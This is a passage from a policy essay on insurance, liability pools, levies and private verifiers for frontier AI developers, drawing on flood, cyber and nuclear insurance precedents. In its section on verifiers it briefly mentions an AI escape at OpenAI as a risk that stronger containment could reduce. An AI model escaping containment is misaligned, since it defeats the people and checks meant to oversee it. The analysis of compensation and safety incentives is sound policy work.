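A better test is to follow the same people over time, as Hudson and Berghäuser (2022) did with German households in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data*. They too found no sign of moral hazard overall, and insurance and precautions still went together. They stress that moral hazard depends on context, so their result may not hold in countries with different insurance rules.

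Some evidence from Florida is less reassuring. Homeowners there with high deductibles on windstorm insurance are more likely to protect their houses against wind. Moral hazard could explain this pattern, but owners of well-protected houses may also choose high deductibles because they expect little damage.

*Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2022) studies homeowners in the flood programme. Building rules require newer houses in flood zones to stand higher, so Wagner could compare owners whose houses differed in protection, as well as their responses to prices. Fewer than 60 percent of homeowners in high-risk zones bought flood insurance, even though the premium was only about two thirds of their expected claims. Owners also based their decision to insure partly on how well their houses were protected.

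An insurer can measure a house's height, so it can correct this kind of selection through its prices. Wagner's finding on take-up may also help explain why moral hazard is hard to detect. To take less care because of insurance, an owner has to think about the risk and who would pay for the damage. People who turn down a policy worth more than it costs are probably not making that calculation.

The evidence on charity hazard is mixed. According to Wharton, households that had received federal disaster aid were less likely to have insurance. They may have learned to rely on aid or been too poor to insure, since low-income homeowners also bought less cover. Studies in other places have found conflicting evidence on whether the effect exists.

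### Why a developer is different

The household surveys are weak evidence about whether cover would weaken developers' precautions. Unlike householders facing a flood, developers influence the chance of an accident, and they employ lawyers and accountants to work out who would pay for one. Householders would also suffer personally in a flood, whatever their policy covered, while much of the suffering after an AI accident would fall on strangers.

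However, a developer may already be taking too little care before it buys insurance. The firm in the earlier example had $2 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. It could halve that chance with a safety programme costing $100 million a year. The table shows the firm's own yearly saving from the programme if it is liable for all the harm it causes.

| Arrangement | Firm's expected saving from the safety programme |
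|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing |
| Cover above a $1 billion retention, at a fixed premium | $5 million |
| Cover above a $1 billion retention, at a premium that fully reflects the programme | $250 million |

At worst, insurance removes the $10 million incentive, which was already too small for the firm to adopt the programme. But insurance can also make the programme clearly worthwhile. The insurer in the last row saves $245 million a year in expected claims and would need to pass on only about two fifths of this to persuade the firm. The premium can therefore be quite inaccurate and still improve safety, as long as it falls when the firm takes precautions.

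The first remedy is a larger retention. A firm that has to pay the first $50 million of each loss has a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a larger retention works badly for catastrophes because a firm can't pay more than it owns. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* suggests that a developer should also pay 10 to 20 percent of any loss above its retention. For a $50 billion accident, even 10 percent would be about $5 billion, more than twice what the firm in the example has.

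The same memo offers a more useful proposal for reducing moral hazard after an accident. The insurer would pay all emergency work costs above the retention for the first 48 to 72 hours, so that the developer would not hesitate to investigate the failure or restore an older version of the model.

Risk-based pricing is the more powerful remedy in theory, but its effect depends on how much the insurer could lose. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, the highest specialist limit available today, the $100 million programme would reduce the insurer's expected payment for the $50 billion accident by only $250,000 a year, so the insurer could not offer a discount larger than that for preventing the accident. A pool would need much higher limits to reward developers for preventing catastrophes.

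The pool would also need to know what precautions a developer takes. A house's height stays the same from year to year, but a developer can shorten its tests the week after an inspection. So inspectors would need continuing access to test results and incident logs, which developers regard as trade secrets.

Conditions of cover can turn a safety promise into a duty, but enforcing them is awkward in liability insurance. A homeowner who breaks the terms of a fire policy bears the loss if the insurer refuses to pay, but if an insurer refuses to pay because a developer skipped a test, the victims may get nothing. It would be better for the insurer to pay the victims and then recover what it could from the developer. For smaller breaches, the memo recommends higher premiums or retentions, with time to correct the problem.

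The threat of losing cover is much stronger if the law forbids developers to operate without it. The insurer would then have some of the power of a licensing authority, so its competence would matter as much as its financial resources.

None of this can work unless developers are liable for the harm they do, because a firm that doesn't have to compensate its victims has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised California's advisers on AI for suggesting that insurance could make companies bear the cost of their risks without liability.

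### When insurers make good regulators

Insurers have sometimes done much of a safety regulator's work. Fire insurers supported a laboratory founded in 1894 that became Underwriters Laboratories, and its tests helped make electrical goods safer. In 1959 American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests still influence car design.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. When they do, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect, meaning that insured firms cause less harm than they would have without insurance.

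Insurance can improve precautions only if firms would otherwise take too little care. Trout gives several reasons to think frontier AI developers take too little. They could not pay for the worst accidents, they are racing for market share, and their safety research helps competitors who did not pay for it. Young companies with confident founders also tend to neglect rare dangers.

Trout expects insurers to add little to a firm's precautions where an accident would mainly hurt its own customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. A firm whose chatbot misquotes prices, for example, will lose sales. Insurers have more to correct when the victim is not a customer and has no business to withdraw. An example is a hospital that loses power because of someone else's AI agent.

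The insurer must then have both good reason and the ability to reduce the risk. An insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood gains when one owner's fire-resistant roof also protects the houses nearby, so it may pay for safety measures that no single owner would. Trout argues that the same would apply to an insurer covering most leading AI developers. He recommends a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that they own. The law would not let them use a captive instead. Trout thinks a broad mandate that accepted ordinary policies from any insurer would achieve much less.

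*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives some encouraging precedents. In one, American employers became clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers surely deserve some credit, but machinery, labour law and the kinds of work people did also changed in those years.

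By the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear plants expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. Their estimate proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. This is good evidence that insurers can price a danger without a long record of losses. But it may apply less well to AI, because a developer may replace its main product several times in a year, while a nuclear plant changes little in ten years.

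Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and could gain from a law that made more firms buy it. Trout says the research was finished before the job began and that AIUC did not pay for it. GovAI and another nonprofit supported the work. Trout's interest is a reason to check the claims about insurers' abilities carefully, but the argument for a single mutual may not serve AIUC, which could lose business to the mutual.

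### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI cover, is much less encouraging. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it did little for security. Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data and used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond a password) even if the encryption was weak and some old accounts lacked the second check. Because insurers could not judge security well, most based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry,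 so *d* in the earlier formula was close to zero.

Insurers also had poor data. Most companies had to report an attack only if it exposed personal information, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use the record in court. Omitting this information reduced what the insurer might owe, but it also made the data on safeguards worse and the next attack harder to prevent. An AI insurer would have the same incentive to discourage such records.

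Trout accepts much of this history but thinks it is out of date. Some cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and cloud companies give them information they once had to ask customers for. Insurers also agree on several requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. But companies had their own reasons to adopt it, since they lose time, customers and money when they are attacked.

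The CSIS report supports both sides. It concludes that the cyber insurance market matured without a way to verify customers' security, but also that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Both could be true if companies could easily claim to meet the requirements and insurers had difficulty checking.

Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based on revenue or the scale of deployment rises as a developer does more business, so it discourages reckless growth. This is true and may be valuable in a race between companies. But such a premium gives a developer no reason to adopt the $100 million safety programme, because the premium would be the same with or without the programme.

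The main disagreement is over whether insurers will pay for a proper assessment. A cyber insurer that collects $20,000 a year from a small business cannot spend $50,000 examining its computers. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, brokers and customers also push for quick, easy checks, and an insurer that demands more may lose customers to competitors. The same pressures would apply to policies for the many businesses that use AI, so the record of cyber insurance is strong evidence that such policies would do little to improve safety.

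This evidence is weaker when applied to Trout's proposed mutual. An insurer that collected $500 million a year from one developer could afford a permanent team of engineers to examine it. If cover were compulsory and only one insurer offered it, the developer could not switch to a less strict one. But no such AI insurer exists, and developers who owned a mutual might prefer to be lenient with each other. Nuclear operators share this problem and seem to have handled it fairly well, but there are many of them, and they do not compete to release a new reactor every few months.

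Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could price crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For the risks of AI agents and for possible catastrophes, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests directly. In cybersecurity, Congress did not pass a broad reporting law until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Trout also supports disclosure rules. The need for such rules is the best-supported conclusion of the debate, because better incident data would help whether insurers or officials do the inspecting.

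### Licensed private verifiers

CSIS recommends another option, which is to license private verifiers to check developers against safety goals set by the government. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would require independent audits and incident reports. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers.

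Some versions would also protect certified developers from lawsuits. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball in which developers could volunteer for yearly audits. Those that passed would not be liable when other people misused their models. SB 813, a failed California bill, would have offered similar protection.

A liability shield is like free liability insurance that pays victims nothing. The developer bears none of the loss from the harms it covers, so its main remaining reason to take care is to keep its certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A shield without a compensation fund would do this.

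Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities could shop among credit rating agencies for a favourable grade, and the agencies had reason to be lenient. The Dispatch has raised the same concern. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, from Insurance Thought Leadership, however, presents rating agencies as a model for measuring AI risk.

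Supporters of verifiers reply that the government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the idea, says that competing verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no corporate donations. Fathom sells no insurance, but passing these laws would advance its main cause.

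Weil answers that a government able to spot a lenient verifier would need much of the expertise that verifiers were supposed to supply. The 2008 financial crisis also counts against relying on licences, because the three largest rating agencies all kept their official recognition afterwards. AI catastrophes may be so rare that a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before anyone had clear evidence against it.

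Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil points out that the organization earned its reputation while it was backed by fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Customers now have a reason to demand honest tests because a faulty toaster would hurt them, but AI systems can injure people who never bought them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares verifiers with the auditors of public companies, but those companies choose and pay their auditors too.

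Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying themselves or hire someone else to do it. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would then have to pay if that developer caused harm. This improves on a verifier with no money at stake, though the record of cyber insurance suggests that a financial stake does not guarantee careful inspection.

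The improvement is also limited by how much the insurer could lose. A $5 billion claim would ruin an insurer with $1 billion, and so would a $50 billion one, so the insurer has no financial reason to care about the difference. Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil therefore proposes making insurers publish their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also expects measures such as stronger containment to reduce large and small risks together. This is plausible for an escape like the one at OpenAI in July, but less so for dangers that cause no small accidents first.

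Stopping developers from choosing who inspects them would also reduce the conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Developers could pay a levy to such a body, which would assign each of them an evaluator. The evaluator could then fail a dangerous model without losing a customer, although it would still lose no money in a catastrophe.

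## Fairness: who subsidises whom, and who is left out

A pool that bases its prices on risk rewards precautions, but it also charges the most to the people in the most danger. Many of those people did nothing to create the danger, and some cannot pay. Every disaster pool therefore has to decide how closely its prices should follow risk, and Britain, France and Spain have made different choices.

### Two standards of fairness

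A fair pool could either charge each member for the risk that member brings or charge everyone the same, on the view that a disaster is a shared misfortune that nobody should have to bear alone.

Suppose a pool covers 1,000 houses against floods that would each do £40,000 of damage to a house. The 100 houses near the river each have a 5 percent chance of flooding each year, and the other 900 each have a 0.1 percent chance. Under the first standard, the riverside owners pay £2,000 each and the others pay £40. Under the second, everyone pays £236. The second standard creates a cross-subsidy, in which the 900 owners each pay £196 more than their expected loss so that the other 100 can each pay £1,764 less.

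Charging by risk rewards precautions, and it means that nobody has to pay for a stranger's choice of where to live. Risk-based prices are also the only ones that last in a voluntary market. If the 900 owners can buy cover elsewhere for £40, they will leave, and the price for those who stay will rise to £2,000 anyway. A pool that charges everyone the same price usually needs a law to keep its low-risk members.

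The hardest case for this standard is a couple who bought a riverside house in 1985. Their decision was reasonable at the time, because England didn't publish detailed flood maps until 2004. Once insurers learn of the danger, the couple's premium rises to £2,000. Their house also loses value, because any buyer would have to pay the same premium.

The second standard protects people like them. If danger depends largely on luck, a small payment from everyone can save a few from ruin. The standard is hardest to defend for a wealthy owner who knew about the river and wanted the view. It is difficult to explain to a tenant in a hilltop flat why solidarity requires helping to insure that owner's property.

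The couple and the rich owner bring the same risk to the pool, but they differ in whether they chose it, what they gained from it and whether they could afford to pay for it.

### How Flood Re works

British households buy flood cover as part of ordinary home insurance. The insurer can keep the flood risk or pass it to Flood Re, which must accept any eligible home. For each home it passes on, the insurer pays a fixed price that depends on the home's council tax band, a category used for local property tax. In England the bands still reflect what homes were worth in April 1991. If the home floods, the customer claims from the insurer and need not know that Flood Re exists. The insurer pays the claim and recovers the money from Flood Re, less an excess of £250.

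Flood Re's *Popular FAQs* gives the yearly prices for buildings and contents together.

| Council tax band | 2026/27 | 2027/28 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (cheapest homes) | £205 | £177 |
| C | £252 | £261 |
| D | £284 | £313 |
| E | £352 | £412 |
| F | £541 | £558 |
| G | £720 | £744 |
| H (most expensive) | £1,613 | £1,667 |

These prices do not cover the cost of the risk. Most of the difference comes from a levy on all home insurers, in proportion to their market share, which they pass on to their customers. The government raised the levy from £135 million to £160 million a year in April 2025. Hansard's *Flood Reinsurance (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) records an estimate that the rise would add £1.60 to each policy, which implies that the whole levy costs a household about £10 a year.

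According to Flood Re's annual report for 2025/26, the scheme had about 353,000 policies and earned £80.5 million in premiums, or £228 a policy. The levy added another £453 a policy. Reinsurance alone cost £211 million, up from £76 million the year before. Flood Re can owe up to £3.2 billion in a year, which should be enough to cover a one-in-200-year flood. It would itself bear about £347 million of a loss that size, compared with around £130 million under its previous reinsurance contracts.

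The scheme has made insurance much easier to buy. Before it began, only 9 percent of households with a past flood claim could get quotes from two or more insurers. Now 96 percent of high-risk households can get quotes from at least 15. The average quote for a household with a past flood claim has fallen from about £4,400 to £1,316.

The scheme excludes homes built since 1 January 2009, unless they replaced older ones, to avoid encouraging building on flood plains. It also excludes businesses, because the levy falls only on home insurance. Larger blocks of flats count as businesses, so their leaseholders cannot get subsidised buildings cover. Flood Re's *How are the premiums set for ceded policies to the Scheme* adds that social housing qualifies for contents cover but not buildings cover.

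A serious weakness of the 2009 rule is that buyers bear the penalty, while the company that builds on a flood plain sells the houses and leaves. On one new estate in Hull, a survey by the local member of parliament found that 90 percent of residents had been refused insurance or had trouble renewing it. Bezy and Roezer (2025) compared Britain with France, where new homes do get subsidised cover. They found no sizeable slowdown of building in flood-risk areas in either country, and higher rates of such building in low-income neighbourhoods. The rule has not stopped building in these areas, though building might have been faster without it.

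### Who gains from Flood Re

Perry Thomas, Flood Re's chief executive, says its subsidies flow from poorer people in the north of England to some of the richest boroughs in the south. According to Insurance Journal's *Rich Britons Reap Biggest Benefits From UK State Flood Program* (2026), Band H, the highest council tax band, contains 0.6 percent of English homes but about 12 percent of the homes in the scheme.

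The floods minister, Emma Hardy, called the system "perverse" in July 2026. She gave the example of a riverside property whose claim cost Flood Re more than £3 million, with repairs that included an indoor swimming pool, a padel court and a five-a-side football pitch (Hansard, *Flood Insurance*, 2026). At the current Band H price, £3 million is more than 1,800 years of premiums.

Garbarino, Guin and Lee (2022), in *The effects of subsidised flood insurance on real estate markets*, measured a less visible benefit, the effect on house prices. They used English property sales from 1995 to 2020, limited to homes that had sold at least twice, with at least one sale within four years of Flood Re's launch in April 2016. This gave them about 1.75 million price changes. They compared homes that had flooded in the four years before a sale with other homes in the same small area that had sold in the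 same years. They left out homes built after 2002, when planning rules became stricter.

Before Flood Re, a recent flood reduced a home's price by 1.6 percent. This discount disappeared after the launch. The scheme raised the price of a flooded home by an average of 1.8 percent, or about £4,100. It also eliminated a 0.4 percent discount on homes that flood maps showed to be at risk, whether or not they had flooded. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the scheme had started in 2013, when the government merely extended an older agreement with insurers. They found no effect, which makes it more likely that Flood Re caused the later change.

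| | High-income areas | Low-income areas |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the price of a flooded home | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Average home price | £364,712 | £195,943 |
| Gain as a share of one year's household income | 14.2% | 3.8% |
| Yearly levy as a share of household income | 0.02% | 0.03% |

(The paper prints 0.07 percent for the price rise in low-income areas, but its own calculation requires 0.7 percent.)

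The table compares a one-off gain with a yearly cost, and only owners of flooded homes received the gain. Richer areas gained more partly because floods had reduced prices more there, so there was more value to restore. Even so, households in poorer areas paid a slightly larger share of their income and gained much less. The researchers' rough estimate is that Flood Re added £212 million to the value of English homes, compared with a yearly levy of about £151 million in England. The scheme may therefore be worth more than it costs while giving more help to households that need it less.

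The study also implies that much of the subsidy went to whoever owned the house when the scheme began, because later buyers get cheap insurance but pay more for the house. If the subsidy ends, the loss will fall on the owner at that time, who may not have had the original gain.

Reforms announced in July 2026 will direct more of the money to poorer households. Flood Re (2026) will cut its yearly price for contents-only cover in Bands A and B to £25 from April 2027. It gives the old price as £52, though its current price list shows £58. From 2028 it will also cap the claims insurers can pass on, so insurers will have to cover the most expensive repairs themselves.

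An MP from a borough with few homes in the lowest bands objected that premiums would become a tax on home values. They already were, because Flood Re has never priced by risk. A better objection is that some pensioners with expensive homes have small incomes. Council tax bands are a poor measure of what people can afford, particularly when they are 35 years out of date.

### Resilient repairs and the 2039 exit

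The law requires Flood Re to end in 2039, by which time prices are supposed to reflect each home's risk. For those prices to be affordable, flood damage has to fall. The scheme's Build Back Better arrangement therefore adds up to £10,000 to a claim to pay for improvements such as flood doors or raised sockets.

By March 2025, insurers with 77 percent of the market had committed to offering Build Back Better. But according to CoastAdapt's *Flood Re in the UK transitioning household insurance*, only 30 percent of flooded households used it in recent floods. An eighth of Flood Re's claims come from homes that have flooded more than once. Under the 2026 reforms, insurers that don't offer Build Back Better will be able to pass on less of each claim to Flood Re. Flood Re also plans certificates that rate a home's resilience, with discounts for owners who get one. These should reach people before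 their first flood, whereas Build Back Better pays only after a flood.

Flood Re does not look on course for its planned exit from the market. It added policies last year, and it says that many of its households would face much higher premiums if it left now. Its prices cannot rise gradually to the full cost, because the regulations let the maximum for each band rise only with inflation, and bands F, G and H are already at their maximum. The Environment Agency expects the number of English properties at risk of flooding to rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050.

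The Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, wants a public decision on Flood Re's future within five years. It told Insurance Journal (*UK Warned of Housing Market Risks as Flood Re’s Future Unclear*, 2026) that the end date was already creating uncertainty among insurers. Flood Re's spokeswoman told Garlick (*Flood Re warns 2039 transition hinges on faster risk reduction*) that a smooth exit was difficult but possible. Thomas, however, has complained that the financial industry is counting on an extension. If lenders and buyers expect an extension, fewer of them will prepare, and a government will find it harder to refuse.

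### France and Spain

France comes closer to charging everyone alike. Since 1982, home and car insurance has had to cover natural catastrophes. Households pay a surcharge on their home insurance at a single national rate, however exposed the home is. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2025), a government planning body, ranks the system among those with the most solidarity. The state-owned reinsurer, CCR, supports the insurers, and the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Remise du rapport de l'Observatoire de l'assurabilité* (2026) confirms that the state guarantees CCR without limit.

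Every household contributes the same percentage of its home insurance premium. At 20 percent, a household that pays €300 contributes €60, and one that pays €1,000 contributes €200. Owners of expensive homes therefore pay more without anyone having to update a list of property values.

France neglected to update the surcharge rate, which stayed at 12 percent from 2001 until January 2025, when the government raised it to 20 percent. By then, repeated droughts had almost emptied CCR's main reserve. According to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, a repeat of the floods of 2023–24 might have forced CCR to call on the state guarantee for the first time since the storms of 1999. CCR expects its costs to rise by 60 percent by 2050. In *L’assurance des catastrophes naturelles* (2026), the Cour des comptes, France's national auditor, calls regular adjustment of the surcharge indispensable.

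French politicians are also debating whether owners of second homes, which are over-represented in the country's flood zones, should pay more for cover. A bill would let insurers raise the surcharge on second homes in exposed areas, and Barusseau (2025), in *Amendement N° 25*, proposed restricting this to homes insured for more than €400,000. Both proposals would limit solidarity by moving away from equal payment where the owner chose the risk, and the amendment would add a test of wealth.

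In Spain, the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, a public body, covers floods and other extraordinary events. It collects a surcharge on insurance policies at rates that don't depend on a property's exposure, and it pays claimants itself. The floods that struck Valencia in October 2024 caused the largest loss in the Consorcio's 71-year history, according to its director general, Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca. *The 2024 Valencia Floods* (Villamayor Pozo, 2025) reports that the Consorcio had paid more than €2.6 billion within about four months. By August 2026 it had paid €4.58 billion and processed 99.6 percent of nearly 252,000 claims, according to La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office.

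That is more than Flood Re could owe in a year, although many of the Spanish payments were for cars, which Flood Re does not cover. The Consorcio's speed is good evidence that a public pool can settle claims on a large scale. Its broad surcharge is also useful, because collecting a little from every policy lets the pool build up money for a disaster in one province. But people without a policy get nothing from the Consorcio and have to rely on other public aid.

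### Whether solidarity extends to AI developers

The case for equal payment is strongest for people who did not choose a risk and gained little from it. An AI developer chooses which systems to build and expects to profit from them. It resembles the owner of a riverside mansion, except that the damage would fall on other people. By either standard, the public has no duty to subsidise the developer's insurance.

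One reply is that the public should share AI's risks because it shares in the benefits. Governments have accepted some responsibility for vaccine injuries on those grounds. Tran asks whether public money should underwrite private technology that does not clearly provide a comparable public good.

Some AI systems may well be worth far more to society than their developers earn from them, for example by helping researchers find new antibiotics. A government that wanted to reward that benefit could give the developer a grant. Subsidised insurance is a badly aimed reward, because it is worth most to the developer with the most dangerous systems, whose full premium would be highest.

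The British house-price study also suggests that subsidised cover could benefit whoever owns a developer's shares when the subsidy begins. Suppose the law required a developer to hold cover worth $500 million a year, and the government sold it for $100 million. If investors valued the company at ten times its yearly profit, the $400 million saving would add $4 billion to the value of its shares. Existing shareholders would gain, much as homeowners did in 2016. People who bought shares later would have paid for the subsidy in the share price, so they would fight to keep it.

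Solidarity applies to victims of an AI accident when the developer responsible is bankrupt or unknown. They usually have a better claim to help than people who bought houses by a river, because they had even less say in the risk.

### Who should pay an AI levy

The fairness of a levy depends partly on how widely it spreads the cost. The table shows four ways to divide the $500 million yearly levy from the earlier example, using illustrative round numbers.

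| Who pays | Burden | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading developers | $100 million each | Careful developers, if all pay the same rate |
| A million businesses that use AI | $500 each | Firms that use it only for harmless tasks |
| All commercial insurance, with premiums of $250 billion | $20 on a $10,000 premium | Firms that do not use AI |
| 150 million taxpayers | About $3 each | People who gain little from AI, including future victims |

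The people who have least to do with the risk pay the least. This makes the less fair options politically easier, because hardly anyone will protest about paying $3. Most British households probably don't know that they pay £10 a year towards Flood Re.

Developers would pass some of a levy on to their customers, as British home insurers do. That is reasonable, because the customers benefit from the systems and the price of AI would then include more of its risk. A levy on developers is also better than a flat charge on AI services, like the one California's electricity customers pay towards wildfires, because careful developers would pay a lower levy and could undercut careless ones.

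Businesses that use AI control some of the danger. A hospital that lets an AI agent change prescriptions creates more risk than a law firm that uses the same model to summarise documents. There is a good case for charging businesses according to what they allow the system to do, particularly if the pool also covers their own losses. A levy based on headcount or total revenue would not reflect this difference.

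A broad surcharge on insurance, like the one TRIA would impose after an attack, is still the hardest to defend for AI. Flood Re's levy is easier to defend because it falls on households, most of which face some risk of flooding and none of which is responsible for it. Taxation is somewhat fairer than a surcharge because people with higher incomes usually pay more, and it could reasonably fund a last layer after the developers had paid what they could.

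A levy on developers' revenue would collect nothing from a developer that gives a powerful model away, although criminals could misuse that model as easily as a paid one. A levy on the computing power used in training would reach that developer but might miss a dangerous model trained with little of it. A levy based on both would be harder to avoid.

Whatever basis a levy uses, the law should set a date for revising it. English council tax bands have lasted since 1991 and France's surcharge went unchanged for 24 years. Both became unfair or inadequate even though the risks changed fairly slowly. An AI levy with a fixed computing threshold could be out of date within two years.

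Until experts can estimate each developer's risk reliably, a pool could reasonably charge developers mainly by scale, with rebates for precautions. Some careful developers would then subsidise careless ones, but the subsidy would at least stay within the industry.

### Who would be left out

If an AI agent shut down a city's water supply, a first-party pool for businesses that use AI might pay an insured restaurant that closed for a week. A resident who fell ill from dirty water would probably have no policy with the pool. To compensate that resident, a scheme would need liability cover or a fund open to anyone harmed.

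A fund for AI accidents should pay victims even if the developer responsible had not registered or paid the levy, and pursue the developer afterwards. A government might want to exclude these accidents because covering them would seem to reward avoidance. But exclusion would penalise the victims, as Flood Re's exclusion of new homes penalises the residents of the estate in Hull.

People in other countries could help pay for the fund without being covered by it. If an American developer raised its prices worldwide to pay the levy and the fund paid only American residents, customers in Brazil would be helping to insure Americans. Donors support CCRIF partly because its members are less able to pay for themselves, but here people in a poorer country would be subsidising people in a richer one.

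Foreign victims would also struggle in court. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead, but it raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws would apply. Countries differ in how much compensation they award and how well their courts and insurers work, so relying on private insurance could leave victims in poorer countries with little.

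A fund could avoid some of these problems by accepting claims directly from abroad. It would then have to decide whether equal injuries deserve equal payments. Compensation based on lost earnings would give a farm worker in Malawi far less than an office worker in London for the same injury. Setting the same minimum payment everywhere would be fairer, though expensive after an accident with many victims. Legislators would probably accept this more readily if the money came from developers rather than their own taxpayers.

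Small losses are easy to overlook. If a faulty AI agent took $250 from each of 20 million bank customers, they would lose $5 billion in total, but almost nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $250. In this case, the bank's records would show who had lost money, so the fund could send payments without asking anyone to file a claim.

Harms that are hard to prove need a different rule. Tran notes that the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies involved put claimants at a disadvantage. Some reforms would therefore treat an AI system as defective unless its developer could show otherwise. This helps when the company has evidence the victim cannot see, but not when nobody has the evidence.

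Suppose 1,000 users of a medical chatbot have strokes, and we know from statistics that 900 of them would have had one anyway. The chatbot caused the other 100 strokes, but no doctor can tell which ones. If each patient had to prove that the chatbot was probably responsible, all 1,000 would lose. A fund could instead pay each patient 10 percent of a full award. It would underpay 100 people and overpay 900, but the total would match the harm, and a developer that had to reimburse the fund would pay the right amount.

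## Pools that pay for harm done to others

Owners of nuclear plants, power lines and oil tankers can do enormous damage to people who have never dealt with them. All three industries have pools that compensate the victims. These pools are closer models for AI developers than flood or earthquake pools are, because their members, like AI developers, create the hazard and can reduce it.

### Strict liability, channelling and caps

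Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that a company was careless, while under strict liability they only have to show that its activity caused the harm. Strict liability helps victims when the company holds the evidence of carelessness and they can't get it. It can also discourage a company from doing too much of something dangerous, since even a careful company must pay for the accidents that care doesn't prevent.

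Channelling concentrates liability on one party. If a faulty valve at a nuclear plant causes a leak, for example, the law may direct all claims to the plant's operator rather than the valve maker. Insurers then have to set aside capital for the accident only once, rather than separately for the operator, the valve maker and the builder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) notes that the operator can generally still try to recover money from the others afterwards.

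A liability cap limits the total that the responsible party owes. It gives insurers a maximum loss to plan for, but somebody else has to bear any harm above it.

### The American nuclear scheme

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear plants, but uncertainty about who would pay for an accident deterred many of them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to the Department of Energy (2021), the Act was meant to guarantee money for the victims of an accident and to help the industry grow by limiting its liability.

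The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the layers as of July 2025.

| Layer | Maximum amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million for each site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies |
| Retrospective premiums | About $158 million a reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | The owners of all the reactors |
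| Extra charge if that is not enough | About $7.9 million a reactor, or $750 million in total | The owners of all the reactors |
| Losses above about $16 billion | Not specified | Congress decides whether to provide more |

A retrospective premium is a payment that members of a pool owe only after a loss has occurred. The industry therefore has a legal duty to produce the $15 billion when it is needed, rather than a fund that already holds it. Suppose an accident did $5 billion of harm. Private insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the reactor owners would pay the other $4.5 billion in equal shares of about $47 million a reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) confirms that the shares are equal for all reactors above a certain size, so the owner of the damaged reactor would pay no more per reactor than the other owners.

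The private layer costs the average site about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the $500 million limit. The catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose for AI would cost 10 to 14 percent of their limit. Nuclear insurers can charge so little partly because they have decades of experience with plants that change slowly. Their exposure is also limited, since American Nuclear Insurers will pay at most $500 million over the life of a site.

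All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, because the Act covers them. Silent cover, which causes so much uncertainty about AI, is therefore hardly an issue for nuclear accidents.

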